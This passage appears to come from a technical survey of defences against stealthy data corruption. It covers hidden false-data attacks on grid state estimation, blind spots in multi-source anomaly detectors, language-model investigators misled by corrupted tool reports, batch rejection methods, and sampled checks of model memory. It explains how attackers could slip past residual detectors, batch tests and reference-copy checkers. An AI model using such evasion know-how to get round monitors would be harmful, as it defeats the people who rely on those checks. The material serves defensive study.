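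An attacker must know H and control enough meters. Liu and his co-authors proved that any m − n + 1 meters are enough to produce some hidden error, because a hidden change must satisfy m − n independent equations, and with one more adjustable reading than equations there is always a nonzero solution. In the example, any two of the three meters are enough. In simulations of a network with 1,122 meters, controlling ten was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen state variable.

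The operator can prevent hidden errors by protecting n meters whose readings determine the whole state. The false data must then be zero on those meters, which forces c to be zero. This protects the estimate only if nobody can tamper with the chosen meters, and Liu and his co-authors warn against assuming that tampering is impossible. They acknowledge that power companies usually keep the network's configuration secret. Their simulations used the linear approximation rather than the full physics.

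### Detectors that combine many sources

Many modern detectors learn from data how sources normally vary together, instead of using a known H. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, October 2026) examined such detectors. Its main test used 2,205 operating cycles of a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Five summary numbers per channel, such as the average and the maximum, gave 85 features. Separate models used these features to predict the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator.

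The detector computed a residual from the r directions in which clean data vary least and raised an alarm when the residual was too long. With r = 8, it caught 82.8% of random single-channel corruptions at a false alarm rate of 3.18%. The researchers then asked whether an attacker who could rescale and shift the readings of one to four channels could change a prediction without changing the residual.

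| Coordinates in the residual | Share of cases in which the detector is blind to first order |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | At least 98.9% |
| 8 | 64.7% |
| 85 | None |

Each case pairs a prediction task with a set of channels that the attacker controls. "To first order" refers to what happens when the changes are very small. Write b for the attacker's changes, g(b) for the residual and f(b) for the prediction. Then

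$$g(b) - g(0) \approx Jb, \qquad f(b) - f(0) \approx \nabla f \cdot b$$

where J lists how quickly each coordinate of the residual responds to each change, and ∇f does the same for the prediction. The detector is blind to first order if some b makes Jb zero but ∇f · b nonzero. The residual may still move, but only by an amount that shrinks with the square of the change. If a change moves both the prediction and the residual by one unit, a change a tenth as large moves the prediction by about 0.1 and the residual by only about 0.01.

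Blindness is almost unavoidable when the residual has four or fewer coordinates. Most of the sets contained three or four channels, which gives the attacker six or eight numbers to adjust, so some combination of adjustments must cancel out in the residual. With eight coordinates, the number of adjustments alone doesn't force a blind spot, so the 64.7% implies that many of the changes had overlapping effects on the residual.

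The zero for all 85 coordinates means that the residual has no blind spot, so a corruption must change it, but the change may be too small to raise an alarm. If the residual in the two-direction example included both coordinates, a step of 0.5 along u would change it but still leave the point well within the ordinary spread of the data.

Chebolu and colleagues therefore also measured how much the residual must change for each unit of change in the prediction. For one pair of channels, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, this figure was about 450 times higher for predictions of the cooler's condition than for predictions of the accumulator's. Both cases used the same detector and channels, so how well a detector protects a system depends on which prediction matters.

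The researchers tested full-sized attacks on sets of one or two channels where the detector had no blind spot. Attacks that targeted both the prediction and the detector made a faulty component look healthier than it was in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, depending on the data split. These attacks raised an alarm about half the time, counting those that caused no error, while attacks that ignored the detector raised one at least 94.8% of the time. The detector therefore hindered the attacks somewhat, but its 82.8% catch rate on random corruptions was a poor predictor of how it performed against deliberate ones.

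The attacker needs to control the chosen channels but doesn't need the exact models. Attacks designed on substitute models had typical effects ranging from about a third of the original size to the full size. Adding sources that the attacker can't reach can remove the blind spots. In a second test, on crop yields, six of the 31 possible sets of compromised sources had a harmful blind spot. Adding a direct check on fertilizer use reduced that number to two, and also checking acreage reduced it to zero.

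### A channel the tools can't change

When sources disagree, a gate may detect a problem without identifying which source is reliable. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) studies this problem with language models that investigate computer-network traffic. Four detection tools each report a traffic type and a confidence level. The language model never inspects the traffic itself, so it depends entirely on these reports.

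Zhang changed the reports of up to three tools, relabeling attacks as "benign" and benign traffic as some kind of attack. Zhang took the confidence for each false report from the same tool's correct reports, so the confidence did not indicate that the report was false. The table shows how often each method identified the traffic correctly when the same tools stayed corrupted for a block of traffic. Declining to answer counts as an error.

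| Method | No tools corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the tools | 100% | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reports only | 100% | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reports only | 97% | 50% | 16% | 0% |
| Fixed rule with an independent check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with an independent check | 100% | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| Independent check alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

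The independent check goes back to the raw traffic, which the corruption didn't touch. It compares the traffic x with labelled examples from the past, and computes a trust score for each possible answer y:

$$T(x,y) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example of any other kind}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example of kind } y}$$

A score above 1 supports y. The fixed rule takes the two most probable answers according to the tools and chooses the one with the higher trust score, but only if that score exceeds 1.

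Because the check alone was perfect, the results show the value of an uncorrupted channel more clearly than the value of any method for combining it with the tools. They also illustrate why further processing of the same reports doesn't help. In a pilot, Zhang gave the language model a probability for each answer, computed from the tools' reports. The calculation added no new evidence, yet with three corrupted tools, the model then followed the false majority almost every time.

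Zhang also tested a less accurate check by giving between 5% and 30% of the past examples a wrong label, which lowered the accuracy of the check alone to between 90% and 59%. Methods that relied on the check then repeated its mistakes, even when all four tools were right. Counting the check as a fifth vote worked better when at most one tool was corrupted, and was at least 98% accurate. With three corrupted tools, the fifth vote could not overcome the false majority, and accuracy fell to between 27% and 7%. An operator therefore needs some idea of how likely the tools are to fail together.

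If an attacker corrupts only three of the tools, the fourth tool's report still differs, which is at least a warning. If the attacker made all four report an attack as benign, with matching confidence, the reports would look much like those for harmless traffic. To defeat the independent check as well, the attacker would have to alter the traffic itself or the past examples. Altering the traffic could fool both the tools and the check, because the check and three of the tools use the same raw features. Zhang did not test this or any attack that adapted to the check. The traffic came from a laboratory dataset recorded in 2017.

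### Rejecting inputs in batches

An attacker who finds one ordinary input that a classifier gets wrong can send it repeatedly. Although each copy looks normal by itself, a thousand copies together do not. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this difference in *Beyond Perturbations* to guarantee few errors on any collection of test inputs, even one chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier.

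The method starts with labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known class of classifiers, C, and stays the same for the test inputs. It then works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier h from C on the labelled examples.
2. It searches C for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those it hasn't yet rejected.
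3. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. Otherwise it stops, and h labels the remaining inputs.

Suppose the model must classify whether u is positive, and C contains every rule that compares u with a cutoff. With 1,000 training points, the nearest points on either side of the true cutoff are about 0.005 apart on average. The trained cutoff falls in this gap, and an attacker could fill the batch with copies of a point between the trained cutoff and the true one. Another cutoff in the gap fits the training data equally well and disagrees with h on all the copies, so the method rejects them. Clean points almost never fall in this gap, so the method rejects few of them.

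The guarantee follows from the stopping condition. The correct rule is in C and agrees with h on the training data. If h still made errors on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct rule would qualify in step 2, and the search wouldn't have stopped. False alarms are rare because the method never rejects a training example, and new clean inputs come from the same distribution. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

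For n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false alarm rate is at most ε* and the share of test inputs that the method accepts and gets wrong is at most 2ε*, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

If d is 10 and δ is 1%, ten million examples of each kind give at most 1.2% false alarms and 2.3% errors. These bounds are too loose for rare corruptions. If one input in 10,000 is corrupt, every corrupted input could get through and the guarantee would still hold. Lowering the error bound to one in 10,000 would take about 900 billion examples of each kind under this formula. Better analysis could reduce the constants, but the researchers prove that for some classes the number of examples must grow like d/ε², whereas ordinary learning needs only about d/ε.

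These checks can't guarantee that most test inputs will be accepted, since the whole batch might be unlike the training data. The total variation bound implies that the rejection rate on the test distribution is at most the false alarm rate plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. Here the bound helps the operator, because it limits how many inputs the gate rejects when the test data have changed only slightly.

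The method can't work without a batch of unlabelled test inputs, so it doesn't suit a car that must act on each sign immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could classify images immediately and run the batch check once a day, so that staff can review the rejected ones. The method also runs quickly only if there is a fast way to find the classifier in C with the fewest errors, which may not exist for complicated classes.

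*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) relaxes the goal so that efficient algorithms are possible. The learner again receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, but it may decline the whole task instead of rejecting individual inputs. If the samples pass its test, it outputs a classifier with low error on the test distribution. The samples must pass with high probability when the training and test inputs have the same distribution. They may fail whenever the distributions differ, even if the difference is harmless, which would leave the operator with no predictions.

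The efficiency results cover classes of functions that simple polynomials can bound tightly from above and below. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks. When the training inputs are bounded, its running times match the best known for ordinary learning, with no assumptions about the test distribution.

An attacker can defeat either kind of guarantee by changing which answer is correct for a given input, because unlabelled inputs contain no evidence of the change. The altered Kerikeri sign is an example of such a change. Goldwasser and colleagues say that they don't address attacks of this kind.

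Other batch tests only check whether a batch resembles clean data. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of incoming images with those of a clean reference set. It sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and measuring how much the shuffled sets differ, which controls the false alarm rate. An earlier test of this type detected 91% of batches of 100 attacked images, but only 59% of batches of 20. The new test also measures how widely the features vary and how they respond to added noise, and it detected nearly all batches of ten at a moderate attack strength.

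That result is less relevant to on-manifold corruptions, because part of the new test relies on attacks pushing images off the manifold. The researchers also acknowledge that harmless changes in the data can trigger it. An attacker can weaken any batch test by mixing corrupted inputs with clean ones. In the two-direction example, shifting all 100 points by 0.5 along u moves their average by five of its standard deviations, but shifting only ten moves it by half of one. The catch rate at 5% false alarms then falls from 99.96% to 12.6%, no better than testing one shifted point alone. Zhou and colleagues tested batches in which as few as 20% of the images were attacked and report better results than earlier tests, but an attacker could corrupt a smaller share.

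### Reference copies

The most direct check compares data with a trusted copy. It catches any change made since the copy was taken, even if the changed data looks ordinary, so its coverage depends on how much data the operator can compare.

In *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate this cost for the working memory of language models, which stores intermediate results that the model reads as it generates text. In June 2026, a silent corruption of this memory disrupted one of their own servers. The memory's structure was still valid and the model kept producing text, so the problem became apparent only when tasks later failed.

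Their checker draws r memory slots at random in each round, and may draw the same slot twice. If B of M slots are corrupted, the probability of missing all of them for n rounds is

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \left(1 - \frac{B}{M}\right)^{rn}$$

The formula assumes that the checker recognizes every corrupted slot it draws, as it could with a reliable reference copy. The table shows how long it takes to find a single corrupted slot among 1,024 with 99% confidence. The last column gives the time for a checker that checks every slot in order.

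| Slots checked per round | Rounds with random sampling | Rounds to check every slot once |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 148 | 32 |
| 64 | 74 | 16 |
| 128 | 37 | 8 |
| 256 | 19 | 4 |

Random sampling needs about 4,700 draws in every row, so doubling the number of slots checked per round halves the detection time. Wei and colleagues call detection time "a budget, not a capability". The corrupted slot is easy to identify once the checker reaches it, whereas no efficient gate can recognize the pseudorandom strings. Checking the slots in order is faster for finding an accidental fault that stays in place. Random sampling makes more sense against an attacker who could predict the order and restore each slot just before it is checked.

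In a test, the checker found two of four corrupted slots after about 17 rounds of 128 draws. The formula gives it an 88% chance of finding each slot, so it would find two or fewer about 7% of the time. The result is compatible with the formula but does little to confirm it. The checker raised no false alarms in 144 passes over uncorrupted memory, so we can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about 2.1%.

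An attacker can defeat the check by altering the reference copy too, by predicting which slots the checker will draw, or by doing the damage before the checker finds the change. A copy also can't reveal a corruption that predates the copy. A stored photograph of the altered Kerikeri sign would match the camera's image, but the road authority's record would show a different limit.
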